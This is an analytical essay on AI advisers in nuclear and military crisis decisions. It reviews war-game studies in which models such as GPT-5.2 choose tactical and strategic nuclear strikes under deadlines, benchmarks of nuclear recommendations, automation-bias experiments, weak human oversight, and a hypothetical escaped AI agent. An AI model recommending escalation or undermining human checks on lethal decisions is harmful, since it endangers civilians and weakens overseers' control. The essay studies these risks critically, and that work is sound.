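The win counts exclude games that a model played against itself. The last two columns show that the other models hardly changed. They were already aggressive without a deadline, and GPT-5.2 became about as aggressive once it had one. In a race for mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat." It then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

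The deadline also made GPT-5.2 harder to predict. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to total victory and expected GPT-5.2 to go no further than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Gemini made a similar mistake in two other games because GPT-5.2 had held back until then. An AI adviser that has learned a rival's habits in quieter weeks could similarly mislead a leader about what the rival will do on the last day of an ultimatum.

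None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when they were losing. Concessions had little value in a contest over territory, so this may be due more to the rules than to the models. But if an AI adviser also avoids concessions in a real crisis, the leader may never see a compromise among the options.

### Last moves and haste

Payne tied the deadlines to particular scenarios, so he could not isolate their effect. The open-ended games were about a strained alliance or a rising power, while the games with a deadline were about a race for minerals, a military standoff, an expected nuclear first strike or a plot to overthrow the government. In the first-strike scenario, he even told the models that success required decisive nuclear action.

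Payne thinks the deadline was still the main cause, because the models behaved consistently across scenarios. The mineral race offers some support for this. Neither state's survival was at stake, yet GPT-5.2's highest scores were 450 and 725, compared with 125 to 450 in its open-ended games. But the side ahead at the end of the race won everything, which also encourages a gamble. Payne mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario in which GPT-5.2 held back when there was no enforced deadline. Those would be a much better comparison, but his list of the nine open-ended games does not include them.

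GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the software randomly escalated its action. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing that action with one up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. Counting those choices instead would lower its median peak from 900 to roughly 790, still far above 175. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

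The percentages are based on few games. GPT-5.2 played six sides in open-ended games and eight in games with a deadline, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

The deadlines did not rush the models, which went through the same steps of reasoning on the last turn as on the first. But the other side could not respond after the last turn, so a last-minute attack had fewer consequences than an early one. Payne's games therefore resemble an expiring ultimatum more than a warning of incoming missiles, though real rivals can retaliate after a deadline has passed.

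An official who tells an AI system that the president has until six o'clock to decide may get more forceful advice than one who doesn't mention the deadline. A government could ask the question with and without the deadline at the same time and compare the answers. If they differ, the leader knows that the advice depends on the deadline and can ask how firm the deadline is.

### Asking the same question again

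In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) studied single recommendations instead of whole games. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the state that needed advice, and gave each version to eight AI models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. They recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers. The share of answers that recommended either threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% to 23% across models.

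Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some scenarios saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. They did not test deadlines. When the added sentences mentioned a strategic strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear options significantly more often. The share of nuclear choices rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM.

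These effects look small next to Payne's, partly because he recorded the highest level of escalation in each game. A model that picks a nuclear option in 5% of its moves will pick one at least once in 54% of 15-turn games, if the moves are independent. But recording the peak cannot explain the difference between his open-ended games and his deadline games, because the open-ended games lasted about twice as long on average and so gave GPT-5.2 more chances to escalate.

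The state receiving the advice affected the models' choices more than the added sentences did. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. The gap also means two rivals could ask the same model about the same crisis and get different advice.

The models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, some of a model's answers recommended a nuclear option and others a non-nuclear one. A leader in a hurry will probably ask only once, and he won't be able to tell from the answer that the model might have recommended something different on a second try.

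An aide could run the question five times at once and report the count, for example three answers for a blockade and two for a nuclear threat. The leader could read that in seconds. The count would reveal random variation but not a slant that all five answers share. Comparing different models has the same weakness when their errors are correlated. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model.

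Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what a real adviser could propose. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models picked it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. The models' alternatives tended to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. The study had no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether experts would have been more restrained or more consistent than the models.

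### Instructions that reduced escalation

Users can make some models less aggressive without technical training. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a war game in which copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries for 14 simulated days. They changed either the instructions or the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. They ran each version ten times and gave the countries higher scores for more aggressive actions.

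| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The last instruction had the model write up to 250 words on reducing risk before it acted. An AI system can do this in seconds and the leader does not have to read the result, so this safeguard, unlike a second adviser, would fit into a four-minute decision window. Lowering the temperature takes no extra time, but it hides the variation in answers from which the leader could otherwise tell that the system has no settled answer.

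Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict AI systems in national security are premature, but one small model and one peaceful starting situation are limited evidence for that. They chose a model with little safety training because they expected it to be harder to control. But they did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their goals, so the calmer decisions may also have been worse.

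A deadline might weaken such instructions too. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 had to reflect before every move. In the game about a plot to overthrow the government, it wrote that time pressure might bias it towards worst-case interpretations, but six turns later it chose several nuclear strikes. Nobody had told it to look for ways to de-escalate, though, so the game did not test Elbaum and Panter's instruction.

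Whoever controls the AI's instructions can also reverse them. A captured leader who finds the AI's advice timid could have an aide delete the sentence about de-escalation from its instructions, and his other advisers might never notice.

### Which answer comes first

People who use AI advice also behave differently when they are short of time. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked online volunteers to choose medicines for sick aliens by following a set of rules. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time and a second-best or wrong one otherwise. Some participants saw the recommendation before they answered, while others answered first, then saw it and could change their answer. Under time pressure, participants saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien. Swaroop and colleagues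 measured overreliance, which they define as how often people gave the AI's answer when it was not the best one.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked both with and without the timer. When the advice was shown first, overreliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked with the timer stayed fast after it disappeared, which made the timer's effect harder to measure.

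The second experiment, with 316 people, separated those who saw the AI's advice first from those who answered first. This time, the timer significantly increased overreliance among people who saw the advice first. Under time pressure, they were faster and overrelied more than those who answered first. The two groups were about equally accurate, presumably because following the AI also helped the advice-first group when the AI was right.

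Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, seem to have found the opposite. Their participants were more likely to follow AI suggestions when they had longer to make the final decision. But they had given an initial answer before they saw the suggestion, and they generally stuck to that answer.

Both results make sense if hurried people keep whichever answer they met first, accepting the machine's answer if they saw it first and ignoring it if they had already formed their own. Psychologists call this anchoring. Neither experiment compared the two orders to test whether anchoring explains both results, and Cao and colleagues found that the effect of time for the initial look depended on the task.

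The order of a briefing may therefore matter as much as its length. In Blair's timeline of an American nuclear alert, the president hears a recommended response before he starts to deliberate. Officers could instead give him the facts, ask what he is inclined to do, and only then tell him what they or an AI system recommend. In the first alien experiment, people under time pressure took 56 seconds when they answered before seeing the advice and 39 seconds when they saw it first. If a president also needed only 17 extra seconds, he would have time for this even within seven minutes, though a nuclear decision would probably take him longer than a puzzle.

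Swaroop and colleagues note that experts who work out an answer before consulting the AI may pay too little attention to good advice. The AI may also repeat a person's mistake and make them more confident in it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (de Krijger, Sonnen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. The experts tended to side with the AI when it repeated their errors. Time pressure appeared to weaken this tendency, so haste may not make every bias worse.

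In both alien experiments, people who overrelied on the AI in the first half tended to do so in the second. A government could use an exercise to find out whether its leader has this tendency. Some volunteers also stayed fast after the timer disappeared, and a leader who gets used to accepting AI advice quickly in a crisis may likewise go on doing so afterwards. The experiments lasted less than an hour and nobody's life depended on the answers, so they are weak evidence about heads of government.

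### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Military crews have made fatal mistakes by trusting a machine and by misreading one. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men on board. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but gave them little practice spotting false alarms. They also lacked a direct link to their headquarters, where others could see more of the airspace. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

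Ten days later, another Patriot shot down an American fighter and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who writes about autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and a commander ordered the launchers made ready. The crew had left the system in automatic mode, so it fired. By choosing that mode, they had given up the chance to refuse, which the first Patriot crew had but did not use.

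On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded a climbing aircraft that was sending a civilian code. But the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, took it for a fighter jet, and some reported that it was descending towards the ship. One officer warned that it might be a commercial flight. The captain acknowledged the warning but decided to fire, less than four minutes after he first learned of the possible threat. Navy investigators concluded that stress and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit what they expected were to blame.

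A general rule to trust either people or machines would have failed in one of these two cases, because distrusting the machine would have saved the Tornado and paying closer attention to it would have saved the airliner. Both crews needed to check their information against a second source. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed somebody with a wider view of the airspace, and the captain of the *Vincennes*, which shot down the airliner, needed somebody to read him the altitude from the screen.

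An AI adviser that read the Aegis data directly might have corrected the crew of the *Vincennes*. But if an officer had told it that a fighter was diving at the ship, it would have based its advice on his mistake. A head of government's AI adviser may face the same problem, because much of its information about a crisis will come from reports that people write in a hurry.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested which people are most prone to automation bias in an experiment published in 2024. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with suggestions from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, not officers or officials, but a leader who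 uses a chatbot every day and has never studied its failures might well be among those who know a little about AI.

### Experts who questioned the machine

Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the experts in Chivvis and Kavanagh's Taiwan workshop questioned the AI adviser before relying on it. This slowed the discussion because they had one more source of advice to assess before they could trust it.

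Their circumstances made it easier to ask these questions. A blockade leaves days to decide, and the crisis was hypothetical. They were specialists in technology or the region, and they were seeing the system for the first time. A cabinet that has used the same system for two years and found it reliable might skip the questions, even with days to spare. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that an AI system may control a decision in practice even when a human is kept involved.

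They also point out that a cautious state may decide too slowly and lose the initiative. Other uses of AI could leave leaders even less time to decide. The workshop considered a fake video showing Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would need time to work out whether it was real, while an angry public might already be demanding a response. Even after officials had exposed the fake, leaders might find it hard to resist those demands.

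Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend that officials practise with AI systems to learn where the systems fail. But officials can also learn the wrong lesson from practice, as the Patriot crews did. If the system is always right in exercises, officials will learn to approve its advice quickly, so they need to see it make mistakes, including convincing ones.

### When a human check becomes a formality

A human check on AI advice is a formality if the reviewer's answer doesn't depend on whether the advice is right, as when the reviewer approves everything or refuses at random.

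Suppose a share q of the machine's recommendations are wrong. The person checking them rejects a share c of the wrong ones and a share f of the right ones. He prevents qc mistakes and causes (1 − q)f new ones, so the check reduces the total number of mistakes only if

qc > (1 − q)f

If 10% of a machine's recommendations are wrong, an official reviewing them has to be more than 9 times as likely to reject a wrong one as a right one to make fewer mistakes than the machine. If 1% are wrong, he has to be more than 99 times as likely. As machines become more accurate, officials find it harder to improve on them and have a better excuse for approving whatever they recommend.

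But mistakes are not equally costly. If approving a wrong recommendation does L times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the condition becomes

qcL > (1 − q)f

With q = 1% and L = 100, anyone who is better than chance at telling wrong recommendations from right ones is worth having. This would apply to a nuclear launch if enough submarines would survive an attack to retaliate later, because a mistaken refusal would then do much less harm than a mistaken launch. It applies less clearly to a ship under attack. Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American ship in the Gulf a year before the *Vincennes* fired, so the captain of the *Vincennes* had reason to fear waiting as well as firing.

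To do better than chance, the person needs information that did not come from the machine, and enough time to use it. The leader in the earlier example has four minutes to decide what to do about an unidentified aircraft. He could spend 30 seconds on the facts and 30 seconds forming his own view. Reading a 200-word recommendation and a 100-word objection would take another 1 minute 15 seconds. That would leave 1 minute 45 seconds to ask an air traffic controller about the most important claim, if the controller was already on the line.

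Officials must also have a realistic option to reject the AI's advice. An official who wrongly overrules the AI will probably take the blame alone, while one who wrongly agrees with it can share the blame with everyone else who trusted it. A council of officials in this position may approve bad advice even when several of them doubt it.

A government cannot tell from approval rates alone whether a check has become a formality. If a system is right 99% of the time, a perfect checker would approve 99% of its recommendations, and a careless one might approve 100%. The government could tell them apart by planting wrong recommendations in exercises and counting how many the checkers reject.

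That test works for factual mistakes, such as a friendly aircraft marked as hostile. It works less well for a captured leader, who might catch every such mistake and still approve an attack he would once have refused. The recommendation fits his new goals, so extra time would not make him a better check. Someone else would have to refuse, and that person would also need time. With only one minute, as the first Patriot crew had, neither could do much more than say yes or no, and the people who configured the system would already have made most of the decision.

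## Whether faster rivals force a state to drop its safeguards

A leader may agree that a second opinion is useful and still believe he has no time to get one. If a rival consults a single AI system and acts on its advice within minutes, a government that still holds cabinet meetings might always respond too late. Generals and officials made much the same argument about railways in 1914 and about missiles in the 1970s.

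### What has to be true

Competition forces a state to give up its safeguards only if four things are true:

1. The rival decides faster.
2. Deciding first brings a gain in the decision at hand.
3. The safeguards are the slow step in the state's own response.
4. Nothing else can offset the loss from being slower.

The crew of a ship may have less than a minute to shoot down an incoming missile, and getting a second opinion could take most of that time. Armed forces therefore let some defensive systems fire automatically under narrow conditions. These systems can kill people by mistake, as Patriot batteries did in 2003, but such mistakes rarely start a war.

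Software that defends a computer network can also act without human approval, because disconnecting a healthy server by mistake usually does little harm. An attack on another country's power grid is more like a decision about war. The other country may treat the damage as an act of war, and an hour's discussion before doing any damage makes little difference because attackers have usually already spent weeks or months getting into the network.

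A leader deciding whether to start or escalate a war rarely knows how fast a rival government makes decisions. The leader can watch how fast the rival's forces move, but people in charge of fast weapons may still decide slowly. Governments also keep their decision procedures secret and may exaggerate their speed to frighten others.

Striking first can bring a large gain. On 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within a few hours. But Israel's cabinet had debated for about three weeks, split evenly in late May, and approved the attack only the day before. Israel gained from surprise and fast execution, and it kept both even though a human council had slowed the decision. A state can often deliberate like this before launching its own attack, provided nobody leaks the plan, but it has less choice when it is the one under attack.

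Safeguards are often a small part of the total delay. In the earlier example of a blockade, detection, communication and execution take ten days. A leader who replaced a three-hour council meeting with a ten-minute AI memo would shorten the whole response by about 1%. In the example of an unidentified aircraft, the other steps take 18 minutes. Deciding instantly, instead of using the 4-minute window, would shorten the response by 18%. Competition is therefore a much stronger argument for dropping safeguards on decisions that take minutes than on those that take days.

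### What AI has sped up so far

The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the best evidence so far of how AI affects the pace of war. It was the first time the US military had used generative AI on a large scale to select targets and plan strikes, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. The main system, Maven, built by Palantir, combined satellite images with other intelligence, suggested and ranked targets, and used Anthropic's model Claude to help with the analysis.

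American forces in Iran struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the campaign and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Aircrews got intelligence about threats in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

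Those savings come from detection and communication (D and C in the formula for the decision window). In principle they give a leader more time to deliberate, but the officers who had to approve individual targets seem to have had less time. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor 2026), says operators had very little time to check whether a target was legitimate.

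On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, though the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the US military's early use of AI in Somalia had reduced civilian harm.

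Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than forty days. But nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were using the Strait of Hormuz. In July Cooper reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets. Feldstein thinks leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. One war can't settle how much speed matters, and a slower campaign might have gone worse. A stronger rival such as China might also punish delay more severely than Iran could, but speed alone was not enough to end this war by the spring.

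These systems helped officers choose targets after President Trump had ordered the campaign. That is very different from advising him on whether to go to war, and there is little public evidence about which advice he took on that decision.

Other states use similar tools. Israel has for years used the AI systems Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets, and American forces reportedly used a system like Maven to help Saudi Arabia find Houthi targets in Yemen. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* says Anthropic has reported that an adversary linked to Iran used Claude to try to target American naval forces. If so, people on both sides of the conflict used the same company's model.

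A military that has built its work around one AI system may also find it hard to stop using it. Hours before the bombing began, the Trump administration announced that it would ban Anthropic from government systems after a dispute about surveillance and autonomous weapons. The armed forces got six months to phase out Claude and kept using it during the war. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the government would have used its powers to keep the technology until it had a replacement.

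AI has had a smaller role in nuclear forces. Paul Scharre and his co-author Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that it is a lower priority at the Pentagon than AI for planning, intelligence and office work. The public evidence so far is mostly about states that find and strike targets faster. The idea that a rival leader will decide on war faster because he follows one AI adviser is still mainly a prediction.

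### A game between two states

Suppose the prediction comes true, and two rival states each choose whether to keep their safeguards or drop them to make decisions faster. The following game is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

If only one state drops its safeguards, it gains f from its speed advantage and the other loses f. If both do, the advantages cancel out. Each state that drops its safeguards has a chance e of starting a war by mistake, which would make each of the two states lose L. Each state's results are as follows, ignoring the tiny chance that both make a mistake at once.

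| The state's choice | Rival keeps its safeguards | Rival drops its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Keep safeguards | 0 | −f − eL |
| Drop safeguards | f − eL | −2eL |

Whatever the rival does, dropping the safeguards changes the state's result by f − eL, so the state gains whenever f is greater than eL. For example, if e is 0.5% and L is 1,000, then eL is 5, and the state gains if f is greater than 5.

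| The state's choice | f = 10, rival keeps | f = 10, rival drops | f = 2, rival keeps | f = 2, rival drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep safeguards | 0 | −15 | 0 | −7 |
| Drop safeguards | 5 | −10 | −3 | −10 |

When f is 10, both states drop their safeguards and get −10 each, although each would get 0 if both kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A larger speed advantage would not help either state, because the two advantages cancel out and only the risk of war remains.

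When f is 2, both states keep their safeguards. A state should keep them even if its rival has already dropped its own, because keeping them yields −7 and dropping them yields −10. The hasty rival has already made a mistaken war more likely, and a second hasty state would double the risk. A state whose rival has no safeguards is therefore justified in dropping its own only if the speed advantage outweighs the added risk.

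Leaders may get these numbers wrong. Suppose f is 2 and e is 0.5%, but both leaders believe e is 0.1%. Each then estimates the expected loss from their own haste at 1 instead of 5, so both drop their safeguards. Each expects a payoff of −2, but the true expected payoff is −10. Leaders would be slow to learn this from experience. At 0.5% per crisis, a hasty state has a 78% chance of getting through 50 crises without starting a war by mistake, and its leader might well conclude that the risk was imaginary.

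Overestimating a rival's speed has a similar effect. If f is 2 but one leader thinks his rival's AI has raised it to 10, he drops his safeguards and gets −3 instead of 0. His rival gets −7 despite having done nothing. The rival may then take this haste as evidence that speed matters and drop its safeguards too, which leaves both with −10.

Capture makes the problem worse. A captured leader who has come to see war as an acceptable test of firmness might put the loss from war at 100 instead of 1,000. His estimate of eL is then only 0.5, so he drops his safeguards even when f is 2, and he can sincerely tell his cabinet that competition left him no choice.

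The game also assumes that a state loses as much by being slower as it gains by being faster. A state that isn't planning an attack may gain little from speed but lose a lot in a surprise attack. Suppose the gain is 2 and the loss is 10. If the rival keeps its safeguards, the leader does better by keeping his (0 instead of −3). If the rival drops them, he does better by dropping his (−10 instead of −15). He should keep his safeguards only if he is more than 62.5% sure that the rival will keep its own. Trust therefore matters in this version, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where a leader does better by dropping his safeguards even if the rival is certain to keep its own.

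Two hasty states might also provoke each other, which would make their combined risk more than twice that of one. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a war might be harder to reverse. The game also includes only the risk of mistaken wars, while a state that gives up its council for speed also loses its best protection against a captured leader in later decisions.

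### Mobilisation in 1914

By 1914 the armies of continental Europe relied on railway timetables prepared years in advance. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once, and planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia could bring its whole army to the front. German generals therefore believed that each day Russia spent preparing left them less time to defeat France.

On 29 July, the day after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation. He withdrew the order that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II. His foreign minister and generals argued that further delay would leave Russia exposed, and he gave the order again the next day. The chief of staff reportedly said he would smash his telephone once the order was given, so that nobody could reach him with another change of mind.

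Germany mobilised on 1 August 1914. The same day, Kaiser Wilhelm II heard that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he asked Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise such a move. The news from London turned out to be a misunderstanding, and the attack in the west went ahead. After the war, a German railway general wrote a book to show that his department could have turned the army round.

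In 1914, moving fast helped less than the planners had hoped. The German attack on France failed at the Marne in September. Russia attacked East Prussia in August, before its army was ready, and was disastrously defeated at Tannenberg.

Deliberation was also a small part of the delay, because mobilisation took weeks and the tsar hesitated for only about a day. Even so, the French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his government that France would lose some 15 to 20 kilometres of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. But the same government kept its troops about ten kilometres back from the border, partly to show Britain that France was not the aggressor. It accepted a military disadvantage to gain an ally, so leaders could still put politics ahead of speed.

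Historians disagree about how much the timetables mattered. In *War by Timetable* (1969), A. J. P. Taylor blamed them for the outbreak of war. Marc Trachtenberg argued in 1990 that leaders understood what mobilisation would lead to and did not lose control of events. If Trachtenberg is right, the timetables gave leaders a reason to hurry towards a war that some of them were already willing to risk. On either view, the belief that speed was an advantage made it harder for those who wanted more time to get it.

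### How the United States adopted launch on warning

American officials argued for twenty years about whether to fire their land-based missiles before an incoming attack hit. The National Security Archive (2019), a private research group that gets government records declassified, has published many of their memos. Critics of early launch were often senior, and most of their objections concerned false alarms.

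In 1960 analysts for the National Security Council pointed out that a president could recall bombers but not missiles, and doubted that he should launch missiles based on a warning system alone. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's secretary of defence, furiously told a general, according to a witness, that the United States would never launch on warning while he held the post, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to ensure that enough survived an attack. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence who was hawkish on the Soviet Union, called launching on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis.

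They had evidence for this in a 1969 White House paper, which reported that half of the initial warnings from one type of radar were false. It also forecast about one false alarm a year from a new satellite system. That forecast helps explain why some people thought the idea would soon become workable.

The pressure to launch quickly came from the growing accuracy of Soviet missiles, which might one day destroy the American ones in their silos. In 1970 Nitze saw three ways to deal with this: building a force that could strike first, launching on warning, or moving all the missiles to submarines. The last would have made speed unnecessary. A 1975 RAND study concluded that the survival of the silo missiles wasn't important enough to justify committing to launch under attack, but it still recommended having the ability to do so, to deter the Soviet Union.

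Most supporters accepted that the risk was real but wanted to keep Soviet leaders uncertain. In a 1975 meeting, Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, said it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational". A Pentagon study for President Carter argued in response that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but that policy should not require such a quick decision.

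On 1 October 1979, planners added an option to launch under attack to the US nuclear war plan. William Odom, a White House aide, recommended cancelling it because the warning systems were not good enough and many of the American missiles would hit empty silos. His memo probably went no further than his boss. On 9 November, a test scenario that somebody had loaded caused a false alarm.

The United States didn't know how quickly the Soviet Union could launch its missiles. Under Carter, intelligence officials reported that up to 70% of Soviet land-based missiles could be ready to launch in about three minutes. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet forces, thinks missiles capable of this may not have entered service until the early 1980s. Soviet officials at first considered launch on warning impractical because their warning systems were too poor, but they too seem to have adopted it later, as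 those systems improved.

Deciding quickly did not guarantee that the United States could launch its missiles in time. A 1981 Pentagon report examined a submarine attack that would hit American command centres three and a half minutes after the first missile left the water. It found no combination of systems and procedures fast enough to order a launch before the centres were hit.

The critics had a good case that the risk was high, the gain uncertain and an alternative available. They lost because the option was expected to provide deterrence immediately and at little cost, while the danger was a small probability that nobody could measure. No false alarm has led to a launch since then, but based on the game, we would probably see the same record if the yearly risk were small but still far too high.

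President Reagan compromised, ordering that the United States should not rely irrevocably on launch on warning but should leave Soviet planners unsure whether it would launch that way. A leader could take the same approach to AI, normally using a council and keeping a fast procedure in reserve. But fast procedures tend to become habits. Blair recalls practising launch on warning about a hundred times as a missile officer between 1972 and 1974, years before it entered the war plan.

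### Automated threats

A state may want to remove humans from a decision even when it has plenty of time. A threat of nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal and everyone expects the leader to back down. The threat becomes more believable if a computer will fire automatically, because the leader can no longer back down. Strategists compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws his steering wheel out of the window. A council that might stop the launch at the last moment would make the threat less believable.

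*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea in three experiments. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin controls the weapons. In the other, an AI system will launch them automatically when it detects a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is switched on.

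| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the UK public | About 1,060 members of the UK public | 117 UK members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems more likely if NATO attacks | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
| Less support for attacking | Yes | Not significant | Yes, by about 9 points |
| An accident seems more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No |

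The members of parliament were more willing to back down when a machine was in control, even though they did not think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would help them justify a retreat to voters. Schwartz and Horowitz consider the incentive to automate somewhat limited because the politicians did not find the threat more credible.

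The experiments also removed one of the main obstacles by confirming in the scenario that the system was on. In reality, Putin could be bluffing or keep a secret way to override the machine. That might bring him some of the benefit without the danger, as long as nobody found out.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Once activated, the system checked for signs of nuclear explosions and whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, so a human still made the last decision. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that a state could use a more automated version to protect a conquest instead of its own survival.

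A threat of this kind doesn't give the other side a reason to hurry. In the Estonian scenario the system fires only if NATO attacks, so NATO's leaders could spend days deciding whether to attack. They would need advice from several sources even more than usual, because nobody could negotiate with the machine after an attack.

### Making delay less costly

A state can lower f by making sure it can survive a first strike, for example by relying on submarines instead of silo missiles. In the game, this might reduce f from 10 to 2, and the state's leader would then do better to keep his safeguards whatever his rival did.

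The same approach works without nuclear weapons. Egypt lost its aircraft in 1967 partly because they stood in the open, and it later built concrete shelters for them. Dispersed airfields, spare communication links and stockpiles of food or fuel would also give a leader more time. But these measures cost money every year, and a state that drops its council instead sees no harm until something goes wrong.

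Perimeter may have had a similar effect. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later said it let leaders wait when a warning was doubtful, because they knew retaliation was certain even if they died. Delegating a decision for the worst case could protect leaders' time to deliberate before that point. But the machine would have to detect the worst case correctly, and a leader might feel freer to take risks with it switched on.

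New technology could make waiting riskier again. Hypersonic and stealthy missiles shorten the warning time, so some American analysts want the United States to have its own Dead Hand. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American officials, raises the possibility that AI could make the oceans transparent, which would expose submarines to attack. A president would then lose the strongest reason to wait.

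### Agreements that are hard to verify

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call it an agreement, but he still counts it as a success that the two governments put the same sentence in their accounts of a meeting. Russia has made no similar pledge.

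The joint statement is weaker than the policy the United States adopted in 2022, which requires human involvement in actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as carrying it out. The statement rules out only delegating the launch decision to a machine, so a leader could read one AI recommendation, approve it within a minute and still say that a human was in control.

States also find it very hard to verify each other's safeguards. Satellites can show missile silos but not how a recommendation reaches a president. A government that proved how its command system works would show an enemy how to attack that system, and could change the software soon after the inspectors left. Vaddi says that each country's military use of AI is a well-kept secret. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that states have not agreed on definitions or rules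 for the principle of a "human in the loop", or on any means of holding each other to it.

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as calling these "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the Chinese government as calling them "AI incidents". An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* raised the more important questions of what counts as an incident and who will answer at each end.

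The channel could help if, for example, an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control broke into a Chinese power company. An American official could call to explain that his government had not ordered the attack. In the game, the call would lower e, the chance of a mistaken war, and have little effect on f. It would work only if the Chinese side waited for it, and a government that had dropped its safeguards might already have responded.

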